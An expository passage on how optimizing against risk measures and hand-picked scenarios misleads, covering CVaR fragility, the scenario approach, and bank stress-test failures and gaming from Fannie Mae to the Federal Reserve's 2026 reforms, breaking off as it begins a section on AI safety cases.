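Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, measured how wrong an optimizer can be when a solution does exist. They simulated markets with five assets modelled on US stock indexes, so they knew the markets' true behaviour. In each run, an investor saw a limited number of months of returns and picked the portfolio with the lowest CVaR in that sample. They then compared the portfolio's CVaR in the sample with its true CVaR.

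In one market, returns were normally distributed. In the other two, each month also had a 5% chance of a shock, drawn from an exponential distribution in one market and a power law in the other. The power law has the heaviest tail of the three distributions. The table gives the lowest and highest CVaR over 50 runs, in each of which the investor saw 50 months of returns. She aimed for an average return of 40 basis points (0.4%) a month and knew the assets' true average returns, which a real investor would not. The last column shows the true CVaR when she minimized the variance, which measures how much returns fluctuate.

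| Market | Perceived CVaR | True CVaR | True CVaR when minimizing variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 171–588 | 621–942 | 613–691 |
| Exponential shocks | 1,053–4,957 | 2,736–10,610 | 2,721–2,992 |
| Power-law shocks | 469–916 | 1,123–1,778 | 1,110–1,242 |

In the normal and power-law markets, the highest perceived figure was below the lowest true figure, so the investor underestimated her risk in all 50 runs. The largest errors in basis points came with exponential shocks, where the worst portfolio had a true CVaR of 10,610 basis points, or 106% of the money invested. Losses above 100% were possible because the investor could sell short.

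Part of this error would exist without optimization. In the normal market, Lim and colleagues also estimated the CVaR of portfolios picked at random, and the estimates were slightly too low. For optimized portfolios, the estimates were generally much further below the truth. The investor had picked the portfolio with the lowest estimate, and an estimate can be low because the portfolio is safe or because the sample makes it look safer than it is.

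CVaR is especially vulnerable because it uses little of the sample. At the 99% level, the worst 1% of 50 months is half a month, so the estimate depends only on the worst month. The investor in effect chooses holdings that had no very bad month in the sample. In the two markets with shocks, a 50-month sample also has about an 8% chance of containing no shock, in which case she is optimizing against a list that omits the main danger. Variance uses all 50 months, which probably explains why minimizing it led to portfolios with a lower and steadier true CVaR, even though variance does not single out large losses.

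These ranges come from only 50 runs, so a single extreme sample may have produced the figure of 10,610. The comparison with variance also depends on the amount of data. With 400 months of power-law shocks and no target for returns, minimizing CVaR did better than minimizing variance, with a true CVaR of 988–1,177 rather than 980–1,580. But 400 months is 33 years, and investors rarely use data more than five years old because markets change.

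### Small errors in the model

Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about CVaR in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*. They consider an investor who picks the position that minimizes a risk measure under a slightly wrong model of her losses. They call a measure "robust against optimization" if the actual risk of the chosen position approaches the risk computed from the model as the model's error shrinks to zero. They prove that VaR fails this test for a broad class of problems, while CVaR generally passes.

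In one example, an investor faces a random loss that follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. She can pass part of the loss on to others, within a budget. Without protection, her 99% VaR would be about 4.6, the amount the loss exceeds 1% of the time.

If she minimizes VaR, she protects herself against everything except the worst 1% of cases. She caps her loss at 0.77 whenever the original loss is below about 4.6, and bears any larger loss in full. VaR doesn't depend on the size of losses in the worst 1%, so protection there would use up her budget without lowering her VaR. Her perceived VaR is 0.77. But if the true average loss is 0.1% higher than she thought, the chance of an uncapped loss is about 1.005% instead of 1%. This is above the cut-off, so her actual VaR is 4.61, as high as if she had bought no protection.

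If she minimizes CVaR at the 97.5% level instead, she caps nearly every loss at about 1.15. Her CVaR stays between 1.146 and 1.152 even if she has misjudged the distribution's parameter by 50% in either direction. Without protection, her CVaR would be about 4.7.

Embrechts and colleagues present their work as a way of measuring Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but the idea applies wherever people can change their behaviour to improve a score. A bank's VaR may be a fair guide to its risk before a regulator adopts the measure, but adoption gives the bank a special reason to hold positions that lose money just beyond the cut-off. On this view, every risk measure gets worse once it becomes a target,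 but VaR deteriorates much more than the others.

A natural repair is to minimize the worst VaR over all models within some small distance ε of the investor's own. In a simplified case that Embrechts and colleagues could solve exactly, this makes VaR formally robust. But the optimizer then chooses a position with a low loss up to ε beyond the old cut-off and the largest permitted loss after that. Embrechts and colleagues consider such positions highly undesirable when ε is small.

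### Why CVaR is both fragile and robust

The two findings about CVaR are compatible because they concern errors of different sizes. Robustness against optimization describes what happens as the error approaches zero. It doesn't limit how fast the risk can grow as the error increases, and Embrechts and colleagues warn that a small change in a model could still lead to an enormous change in practice. An estimate from 50 months of data already has a large error.

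The investors' options also differ, because the theorem for CVaR places upper and lower bounds on the loss in each state, while the investors in the simulation could take very large short positions. If a problem has no solution, as with the two assets above, Embrechts and colleagues count the measure as not robust.

Neither result protects against an event that is missing from the model. One reason is that a model can omit only a rare event and still not be close to the truth in the sense that the theorem for CVaR requires. The previous section added a loss of 10,000 with a probability of 0.1% to a list of losses from 1 to 100. This event raises the average loss by about 10, from roughly 50 to 60, so a model without it is not close in that sense.

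The exception is a position with a known maximum loss, because that maximum also limits the error from omitting a rare event. An investor with a reliable cap on her losses can therefore tolerate some ignorance about rare events of any kind.

The cap on losses must also hold in the omitted event. In the example with exponential losses, CVaR is robust because someone else has agreed to pay the part of any loss above 1.15. The calculation uses a fixed function of the modelled loss for that payment. If the omitted event bankrupts whoever promised to pay, the cap disappears when the investor needs it.

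### A guarantee for random scenarios

Calafiore, Campi and Garatti developed the scenario approach, an engineering method that accounts for the optimizer's search. It bounds how often a design will fail when an engineer has optimized it against a sample of scenarios. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) describes it as a technology that relies on random sampling.

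For example, an engineer might look at *N* randomly drawn years and build the cheapest wall that would have held in all of them, which is exactly as high as the highest flood. If next year comes from the same source, it is as likely as any of the other *N* years to have the highest flood of all *N* + 1, so the chance that its flood is higher than the wall is 1/(*N* + 1). With 99 years of records, that chance is 1%.

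Most designs involve more than one number. Suppose the engineer chooses *d* numbers and the problem is convex, which means roughly that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Then at most *d* of the scenarios, called the support scenarios, determine the best design, just as the highest flood alone determined the height of the wall. The engineer could delete any one of the others and get the same design.

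If the design fails in one more randomly drawn scenario, adding that scenario to the list would change the design, so it would be a support scenario of the longer list. At most *d* of the *N* + 1 scenarios can be support scenarios, and the new one is as likely as any other to be among them. The average chance of failure is therefore at most *d*/(*N* + 1). O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) derive the same bound by a different route in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*.

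This is an average over many possible samples, and an engineer might be unlucky with hers. A stronger version says that, except with a small probability β of drawing a misleading sample, the design's chance of failure is at most ε. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, use a simple condition that is enough to ensure this:

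*N* ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + *d*)

For ε = 1%, β = one in a million and *d* = 10, the engineer needs 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,764 scenarios. If she wants to be more certain, reducing β to one in a trillion adds only about 2,760 scenarios. But to limit the chance of failure to one in a million, she would need about 48 million scenarios, because *N* is proportional to 1/ε.

The simple condition asks for more than necessary. Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019), in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, give a sharper one. Imagine *N* independent trials, each with a probability ε of failure. It is enough that the chance of seeing fewer than *d* failures is no more than β:

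C(*N*, 0)(1 − ε)ᴺ + C(*N*, 1) ε(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻¹ + … + C(*N*, *d*−1) εᵈ⁻¹(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ⁺¹ ≤ β

With the same numbers, about 3,260 scenarios are enough. If the engineer had fixed her design before seeing any scenarios, she would have needed only about 1,375 to test it. She needs the extra scenarios because she used them to search for a design, and how many extra she needs rises with *d*, the number of things she was free to adjust.

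Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) explain in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* that an engineer can use the same data to design something and to certify its reliability, without a separate set of tests. If she prefers a separate test, she can use 1,375 fresh scenarios, but only if she does not adjust the design after seeing the results and then retest it on the same scenarios.

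The guarantee is much harder to obtain when the problem is not convex, as with the training of most AI models. Geng and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every scenario is a support scenario, so the theory guarantees nothing. They also use a formula that limits the failure rate after the problem is solved, based on how many scenarios the solution depended on. With 4,764 scenarios and β at one in a million, the guaranteed limit is about 1.9% for a solution that depends on ten scenarios and about 10% for one that depends on a hundred.

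### Why a hand-picked list earns no such bound

A less exact proof of the guarantee shows where it needs random draws. Pick any *d* of the *N* scenarios and work out the best design for those alone. The other *N* − *d* had no influence on it, so they act as fresh tests. If the design's true chance of failure is above ε, it passes each test with a probability below 1 − ε. Because the draws are independent, the engineer can multiply these probabilities, and the chance that a bad design passes all the tests is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. She does not know in advance which *d* scenarios will turn out to be the support scenarios, so she adds up this chance over every possible choice:

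probability of a misleading sample ≤ C(*N*, *d*)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ

This cruder bound would require about 8,900 scenarios in the example, but it makes the same kind of promise.

Both the "fresh tests" and the multiplication fail for a list chosen by hand. Suppose an engineer designs a roof using 4,764 days she chose from summer records. The roof passes on all of them but collapses whenever it snows. If snow falls on 5% of days, the roof's chance of failure is five times the supposed maximum of 1%. Testing the roof on more summer days, however many, would not have revealed this, because it doesn't snow on any of them.

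A hand-picked list can be better than a random one. An engineer who includes a blizzard may build a much better roof than one who draws 50 random days and happens to get none with snow. But she can't calculate the roof's probability of failure by counting her scenarios, because she didn't draw them at random. For the same reason, a bank that survives 20 scenarios chosen by its supervisor has not shown that it would survive 95% of what could happen.

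If scenarios are drawn at random from a computer model, the guarantee holds, but only for the model's distribution. Wu and colleagues draw a system's starting states uniformly from a chosen region, and note that this is a reference for measuring the size of a set rather than the true distribution of states. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), which applies the approach to controlling machines, also assumes independent draws from a single distribution. If a simulator cannot produce snow, a system could meet a 1% limit on failures in the simulator and still fail every time it snows.

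The decision can also change the distribution. A town that builds a flood wall may attract houses to the land behind it, and records from before the wall would then be out of date. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) deals with problems of this kind. Its guarantee applies to a fixed decision and bounds the chance of failure under the distribution that results from that decision. The scenarios must be drawn from that same distribution, so past records alone would not be enough.

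Even where the guarantee holds, it limits only how often a design fails, not how badly. The failures in that 1% of scenarios could be puddles or collapses. An assessor could meet the theorem's conditions by writing 100,000 scenarios by hand and drawing 4,764 of them at random. She could then say that the design probably fails in no more than 1% of the 100,000, but the guarantee would not cover an event missing from her list, because that event could not have been drawn.

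## What bank stress tests missed and how banks adapted to them

Hand-picked scenarios carry no statistical guarantee, so the best evidence about bank stress tests comes from institutions that passed one and then went through a real crisis.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the US government chartered to support home lending, buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them for investors. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law created a supervisor for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to use a stress test to set how much capital they had to hold. OFHEO took almost ten years to develop the test, which came into force in 2002. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, call the test a "spectacular failure".

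The law required OFHEO to base the test on the worst mortgage losses that any sizeable region had suffered. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It then built a statistical model of how likely borrowers were to default or repay early, given the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house and a few other facts. Every quarter, OFHEO used this model to simulate ten years of the companies' mortgages, with house prices moving as they had in Texas and its neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. It ran the simulation once with a sharp rise in interest rates and once with a sharp fall. Each company needed enough capital to stay solvent throughout, plus 30% for management and operational risks.

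Both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In a 2002 paper published by Fannie Mae, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. They put the chance of conditions as bad as the test's at less than one in 500,000. In early 2008, with house prices already falling, the test still showed that both companies could survive ten bad years. On 6 September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the rescue eventually cost the US Treasury $187.5 billion.

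The companies also had to meet a much simpler minimum, a fixed percentage of their assets and guarantees. From 2003 to 2007 that rule required Freddie Mac to hold capital of between 3.0% and 4.5%, while OFHEO's stress test never required as much as 2%, so the stress test was the weaker constraint. Some of the passes were also doubtful because Fannie Mae's accounts were wrong. The corrected figures put its capital below the simple minimum in 2002 and 2003.

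### Which part of the test failed

In OFHEO's scenario, house prices fell by 11% from peak to trough, but they actually fell by 18%. The scenario also had prices rising for the first ten quarters, which protected new mortgages in the years when their risk of default was growing.

To judge the model separately from the scenario, Frame and colleagues gave OFHEO's model the actual path of house prices and interest rates. For 2007 and 2008, it still predicted that only about 0.5% of 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would default within two years. The real figures were about 2.0% and 2.5%, four to five times the prediction. A harsher scenario would not have corrected this error, because the model underestimated defaults even with the correct house prices.

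OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In the older data, borrowers who owed more than 90% of their home's value at the start were about four times as likely to default as those who owed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in newer data was 16. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter, using only data available at the time, the errors after 2006 fell by about half. Adding borrowers' credit scores, the quality of their paperwork and local unemployment reduced the errors further.

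They then calculated when different versions of the test would have shown that the companies had too little capital for these mortgages.

| Model | House prices in the scenario | First warning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | OFHEO's 11% fall | None before the rescue |
| Updated, with more information on borrowers | OFHEO's 11% fall | About mid-2007 |
| Updated, with more information on borrowers | The actual path after 2006 | End of 2006 |

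The last row uses house prices that nobody could have known in 2006, so it helps explain the failure, but OFHEO could not have run that test. The middle row is more damaging to OFHEO, which could have updated its model without foresight.

Even a warning in 2007 would have come after lenders had made many of the worst loans. The test covered only mortgages that the companies already held or guaranteed, but they failed mainly because of loans made in 2007 and 2008. In the 1990s, officials had discussed including future loans but decided it was not worth the trouble, because they would have had to guess how many loans the companies would take on and how risky these would be. The test therefore omitted the danger from new loans. It did include a fall in house prices, but understated both the size of the fall and the losses it would cause.

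Frame and colleagues argue that a test is not necessarily flawed because its scenario was milder than the real crisis. A scenario harsh enough to ensure that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could never fail might have cost more than the extra stability was worth. This is a reasonable defence of the 11% figure but not of the model, because a supervisor who decides to protect against an 11% fall in house prices still needs to know how many borrowers would default.

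### The 2009 test and its public backstop

The US test of 19 large banks in early 2009 is the main success in the history of stress testing. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, was at the Treasury at the time, and in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) he describes the test as an ad hoc measure to restore confidence in US banks. Supervisors published each bank's results and told the ten banks that fell short to raise about $75 billion in total. Investors largely believed the figures, and nine of the ten raised the money without new help from the government.

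The scenario was not especially harsh, since it assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009 and the actual average was 9.3%. Frame and colleagues also attribute the test's credibility partly to the Treasury's promise of capital to any bank that fell short and could not raise money privately. Without such a promise, announcing that a bank needs $10 billion can start the panic that the test is supposed to prevent, so supervisors have a reason to go easy on weak banks. The promise allowed them to publish bad news. The Treasury closed the programme later that year without investing anything through it, although it gave more money to the tenth bank, GMAC, through a different programme.

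The success of the 2009 stress test is weak evidence that its scenario was well chosen, because the test also gave investors detailed figures when they had few, and the government backed the banks that did badly. Later US tests have served a different purpose, since most took place in calm years. In her *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook credits them with letting supervisors raise possible weaknesses with banks well before these became serious.

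### Europe in 2010 and 2011

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and found that only seven needed more capital, €3.5 billion in total. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, the cost of supporting its banks forced Ireland to accept an €85 billion rescue from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, and by the end of the year the Irish state had taken control of Allied Irish. In March 2011 the Irish central bank examined the loans of four banks more thoroughly and concluded that the banks needed another €24 billion.

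In the next European test, in July 2011, the French-Belgian bank Dexia had a capital ratio of 10.4% after the adverse scenario, more than twice the 5% pass mark. Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it in October. Dexia held large amounts of southern European government debt and depended on short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped renewing. The test measured capital, and a bank can run out of cash while its capital ratio still looks healthy.

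In 2010 and 2011, investors' greatest fear was that a government such as Greece would default. The EU's 2010 stress test reduced the value of government bonds that banks held for trading, but not of the much larger amount they planned to hold until repayment, on which supervisors assumed no EU government would default. The 2011 test required banks to set aside some money against losses on those bonds, based on credit ratings, but its scenario still included no default. In March 2012, private holders of Greek bonds lost more than half of the bonds' face value.

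Supervisors knew a Greek default was possible, since newspapers discussed it every day, but they left it out of the test. EU governments had created a rescue fund in May 2010 partly to prevent such a default, and publishing a scenario in which the fund failed would have been awkward for official bodies. Europe also had no common backstop for its banks comparable to the US Treasury's promise in 2009, so supervisors would have had trouble dealing with a harsher result.

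Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) note in *Modeling Your Stress Away* that critics complained the weakest banks had done best, especially in 2011. They also cite a study by Philippon and colleagues that found the 2011 and 2014 tests informative and saw no bias in favour of particular kinds of bank. The two views can be reconciled because the tests published each bank's holdings of government bonds by country. The official scenario left out the most important event, a Greek default, but anyone who thought one likely could use this data to work out the losses.

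### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion of assets when it failed in March 2023, and it had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. A 2018 law and the rules that followed had eased the requirements for banks of its size. Its first test would have been in 2024.

The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In the year before the failure, the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to more than 4.5%. By the end of 2022, the bonds the bank intended to hold until repayment were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, a loss nearly as large as its equity. On 8 March it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day.

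Taking the test would probably not have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve published its 2022 scenario about a month before it began raising rates. In that scenario, as in a typical recession, short-term rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell. Rates also fell in the 2023 scenario, and either scenario would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. In 2023 the Federal Reserve also tried out a market shock with higher inflation and rising rates, but applied it only to the trading operations of the largest banks.

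A scenario with rising rates might have missed the problem too. Accounting rules allowed the bank to ignore falls in the price of bonds it planned to keep, and the test could not represent depositors all leaving within two days. For the test to give a clear warning, at least three things would have had to change: which banks took it, the path of interest rates in the scenario, and how the model treated bonds and deposits.

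The bank's own risk models had shown that it was too exposed to interest rates. According to Barr's review of the failure for the Federal Reserve, managers responded in 2022 by changing the assumptions about how long deposits would stay. This lowered the measured risk, but the bonds remained on the balance sheet.

### Banks that change their models

One bank's convenient change of assumptions could be an isolated case of bad management. Niepmann and Stebunovs looked for the same behaviour across Europe, where the European Banking Authority (EBA) writes the scenarios and banks project losses with their own models. Supervisors then review the projections and can challenge them.

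Niepmann and Stebunovs could not see the banks' models, but the EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan and year. They used these figures to estimate, separately for the 2014 and 2016 tests, how each bank's projected losses responded to economic growth, unemployment and inflation. This gave them an approximate model for each bank in each test. They could then put the 2016 scenario through a bank's 2014 model to see what the bank would have reported if it had changed nothing.

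Suppose a bank's 2014 model projects a loss of €10 billion in the 2014 scenario and, for the same loans, €13 billion in the 2016 scenario. Its 2016 model projects only €10.5 billion in the 2016 scenario. The new scenario has added €3 billion to the projected loss, and the new model has removed €2.5 billion. In a sample of 50 observations, Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the banks whose projected losses would have risen most because of the new scenario also had the largest reductions from changing their models. The relationship was statistically significant at the 1% level.

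A later summary, *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), estimates that total projected credit losses in 2016 would have been about 28% higher if banks had kept their 2014 models. The difference was 1.7% of core capital for the average bank, but averaged 15% for the ten banks that benefited most.

The pattern could reflect ordinary risk reduction, since a bank with safer loans should project smaller losses. It remained when Niepmann and Stebunovs controlled for how risky each bank's loans were under the capital rules, but for many loans that measure also comes from the bank's own models, so it is not an independent check. The models' overall accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against another innocent explanation, that banks had improved their models. Accuracy tended to improve at weaker banks, possibly because supervisors examined their models more closely, and to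 worsen at stronger ones.

Estimation error could also explain some of the pattern. Both halves of the comparison use the same estimate of a bank's 2014 model. If that estimate overstates losses under the 2016 scenario, the scenario will seem to add more to losses than it did, and the model change will seem to remove more.

In the two days after the 2016 results, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced their projected losses most, and so did the price of insurance against those banks defaulting. If investors had thought the loans were safer, that insurance should have become cheaper. They seem to have expected supervisors to require less capital, which would benefit shareholders but hurt the banks' lenders.

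### The same incentive in everyday capital rules

Banks also use their own models to set capital outside stress tests, which gives researchers more data. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied German banks after new rules in 2007 let them calculate capital requirements from their own risk estimates. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the two systems. According to Niepmann and Stebunovs's summary of the results, the default rates banks estimated were lower than the actual rates. Loans made under the model-based system defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, yet required significantly less capital.

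The financial crisis began soon after the change, and any model fitted to calm years would have predicted too few defaults, but the crisis affected loans under both systems. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they underreported, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew more about the risk than the capital model showed.

American evidence is in some ways cleaner. Plosser and Santos (2014) studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same company. Banks with little capital reported lower estimates of risk than other banks in the same loan. Because the banks share the borrower, it is hard to attribute the lower estimates to a choice of safer borrowers.

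### Changes in lending and dividends

Supervisors want banks to adapt to stress tests in some ways. In *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending*, Bräuning and Fillat (2021) used data on individual US loans up to 2016 and found that banks cut back on the loans that added most to their stress-test losses. Investment then grew substantially less at companies that borrowed from banks with worse stress-test results.

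If the Federal Reserve's model ranks loans correctly, these banks became safer, though their borrowers were somewhat worse off. If the model underestimates the risk of some loans, a bank that follows it will move toward those loans, much as the baker chose the supplier who did not test for contamination. The lending data look the same in both cases, so a researcher would need to follow the loans through a recession and check whether the ones the model rated safer lost less.

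A study co-written by Suzanne Steele compared US banks just above and just below the size thresholds in the stress-testing rules. Banks close to a threshold are similar in size, which makes this a better comparison than one between all tested and all untested banks. Brattle's *Suzanne Steele Authors Article on Stress Testing and Bank Business Patterns* reports that testing reduced the banks' risk-taking but made their lending more concentrated. Moving out of loans that do badly in a recession is sensible, but a bank with most of its money in one kind of "safe" loan is in trouble if that market suffers a shock the test scenarios omit.

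*An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) compared US banks that took the tests with banks that did not. The tested banks lowered their dividends significantly more, according to Sahin's summary (2020). A bank that pays out less keeps more capital, so this may be the caution that the tests should produce. It would be window dressing if banks raised their capital for the test and let it fall again afterwards. The comparison is less exact than Steele's, because tested banks are generally much larger than untested ones and have other reasons to behave differently.

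### Results that banks can predict

A bank that can forecast its stress test result can plan around it without changing its model or its loans. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) compared the Federal Reserve's 2013 and 2014 tests and found that, for banks that took both, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. An outsider could have used the 2013 results to predict how the banks would rank in 2014.

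This does not prove that anyone was gaming the tests, because a bank's loans change little in a year, and two recession scenarios with similar movements in jobs and property prices will hurt the same banks. But supervisors learn little from a second test that ranks banks in the same order. Testing for something else would have been more useful, as Parlatore and Philippon's model of an inquisitive regulator suggests.

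Predictable results may also lead banks to hold less capital. A bank that is unsure of its result needs some capital above the requirement in case the result is bad. Gallardo and colleagues (2016) found that results had become more stable and that more sophisticated banks were keeping their capital closer to the minimum. The banks' trade association disputes part of this. Its economist Francisco Covas found lasting differences between banks' own projections and the Federal Reserve's, and could only partly predict them.

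### The dispute over publishing the models

Unlike European banks, US banks cannot change the model that determines their result, because the Federal Reserve applies its own model to all of them. For years it kept many of the model's details secret, but it began releasing significantly more information with the 2019 test (Federal Reserve, 2019). A bank that knows the model exactly can improve its score by changing what it holds.

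Suppose a stress test's model projects a 2% loss on loans to shopping centres and a 5% loss on loans to warehouses, when a real recession would cause a 5% loss on both. A bank that has read the model can swap $10 billion of warehouse loans for shopping-centre loans, which cuts its projected loss by $300 million without changing its real risk. If many banks do the same, they also end up exposed to the same market. A bank that knows nothing about the model cannot do this, but it may refuse a good warehouse loan because it fears how the loan would look in the test.

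In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Leitner and Williams analyse whether regulators should reveal their stress-test models. In their theory, revealing the model leads banks to game it, while secrecy makes them invest too little in assets that would benefit society. The regulator can counter this excess caution by making the secret test easier to pass, but it may still do better to reveal something about the model, for example if capital shortfalls would not do much harm. The better choice depends on how much banks would game a published model and how much good lending they now avoid, and nobody has measured either very well.

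Banks put more weight on fairness and law. A US agency normally has to publish a binding rule in draft and consider public comments, a process called notice and comment, but the Federal Reserve did not do this for its stress-test models. In December 2024 banking groups sued, complaining that opaque models had produced volatile and sometimes unjust capital requirements (Hintze, 2026). The Federal Reserve had announced just beforehand that it would revise the test, citing changes in administrative law (Federal Reserve, 2024). The two sides later agreed to pause the case while the Federal Reserve prepared to disclose the models, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025).

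Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny", as quoted in RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025). Some evidence supports her view. Bird and colleagues (2015) found that the Federal Reserve seemed to tilt its published projections in favour of large banks and against poorly capitalized ones. Outsiders are more likely to notice such a tilt if they can see the model.

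### What the Federal Reserve proposed and what Barr feared

In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's stress test results over two years to make capital requirements less volatile. In October it issued two more proposals, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) summarizes. In the first, the Fed sought public comment on its models and its rules for designing scenarios, and proposed that it would seek comment every year on new scenarios and important model changes. In the second, it sought comment on the 2026 scenarios.

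Barr voted against the October package and listed ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expects banks to buy riskier assets whose losses the published models underestimate. For the test, they could also put on hedges that they could not maintain in a real crisis. He thinks banks will neglect their own risk management and adopt the Federal Reserve's view of risk, producing a "model monoculture" in which everyone overlooks the same things.

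Barr also describes a "one-way ratchet". Banks will object to any part of a model that overestimates their losses and say nothing about the parts that underestimate them. If the Federal Reserve corrects only the errors it hears about, capital requirements will drift downward even if every comment is accurate. This seems to be one of his strongest points, because it does not assume that any bank behaves badly. More comments from academics and consumer groups would help, but these groups know less about the loans and have less to gain from writing a long technical letter.

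Barr calculates that the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or about $115 billion of capital. The Board expected changes to its model of banks' revenues to offset most of this increase. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates, and banks would have a reason to make them more optimistic. The Board acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

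Barr's worry that public models would stop changing has a precedent in OFHEO's test. As the law required, OFHEO published every scenario, equation and parameter of its model. Frame and colleagues suggest this may be one reason it never updated the model, since every important change would have required another slow round of rule-making. The Federal Reserve's plan includes an annual review, which should make updating easier than it was for OFHEO. But each update would still need months of consultation, and Barr questions whether the staff can finish the work on that schedule.

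The Federal Reserve published its proposed 2026 scenarios in October 2025, more than two months before the date of the balance sheets the test would use. A bank therefore had time to sell the assets that did worst in the scenarios before that date and buy them back in January.

### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve adopted scenarios very similar to those it had proposed, but with smaller shocks to certain securities and commodities. It also kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, so that the next buffers could be based on models that had been through public comment. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented from both decisions. He objected that the buffers would no longer reflect banks' current risks, and that the Board had made several model changes that softened the test but left out others that would have kept it realistic.

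In the June stress test, the largest banks had their smallest combined fall in capital since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. Barr had already described the proposed scenario as being at the low end of severity compared with earlier tests, while the Federal Reserve said that its models were largely unchanged from the previous year. The banks may also have been in better shape. The headline result cannot separate the effects of the scenario, the models and the banks' condition. To do that, someone would have to run the new balance sheets through the old scenario and models, as Niepmann and Stebunovs did for Europe.

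*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by a vote of six to one, with Barr against. According to 鲍's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the rules keep the proposed yearly round of public comment. They also subject banks with large trading operations to two market shocks instead of one, and count the shock that causes the larger loss. The second shock makes it a little harder for a bank to arrange its trades around a single published scenario.

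From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's two most recent results when it sets the buffer. It expects the changes to make requirements about 50% less volatile from year to year without materially changing their overall level. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure for the averaging. Write *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃ for a bank's results in three successive years. Without averaging, the buffer in the third year changes by *X*₃ − *X*₂. With averaging, it changes by

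(*X*₃ + *X*₂)/2 − (*X*₂ + *X*₁)/2 = (*X*₃ − *X*₁)/2

If the results vary independently around a stable level, *X*₃ − *X*₁ is typically as large as *X*₃ − *X*₂, so averaging two years' results typically halves the change in the buffer from year to year. But averaging treats real changes in risk the same way as noise. If a bank takes on a dangerous new business and its projected loss of capital rises from 3% to 5%, its buffer will at first reflect a loss of only 4%.

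Banking groups welcomed the rules and said public participation would make the test more accurate. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, called the test "increasingly hollow" and wanted the Federal Reserve to stop using it to set capital. Barr had suggested something similar in 2025, with standard buffers for all banks and extra capital for those where supervisors saw a need. Banks would have less reason to game the test if their scores no longer determined their capital, and supervisors could try unfamiliar scenarios without a dispute over each one. But supervisors would also have less power over a bank that did badly, because they would have to argue for any extra capital case by case.

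## How a safety case argues from a list of hazards

A safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe, and readers have to judge whether the argument supports that claim, whereas a bank passes a stress test if its capital stays above a set ratio. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the UK nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets goals, and the operator, who should know the system best, explains how it meets them.

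### From the top claim to the evidence

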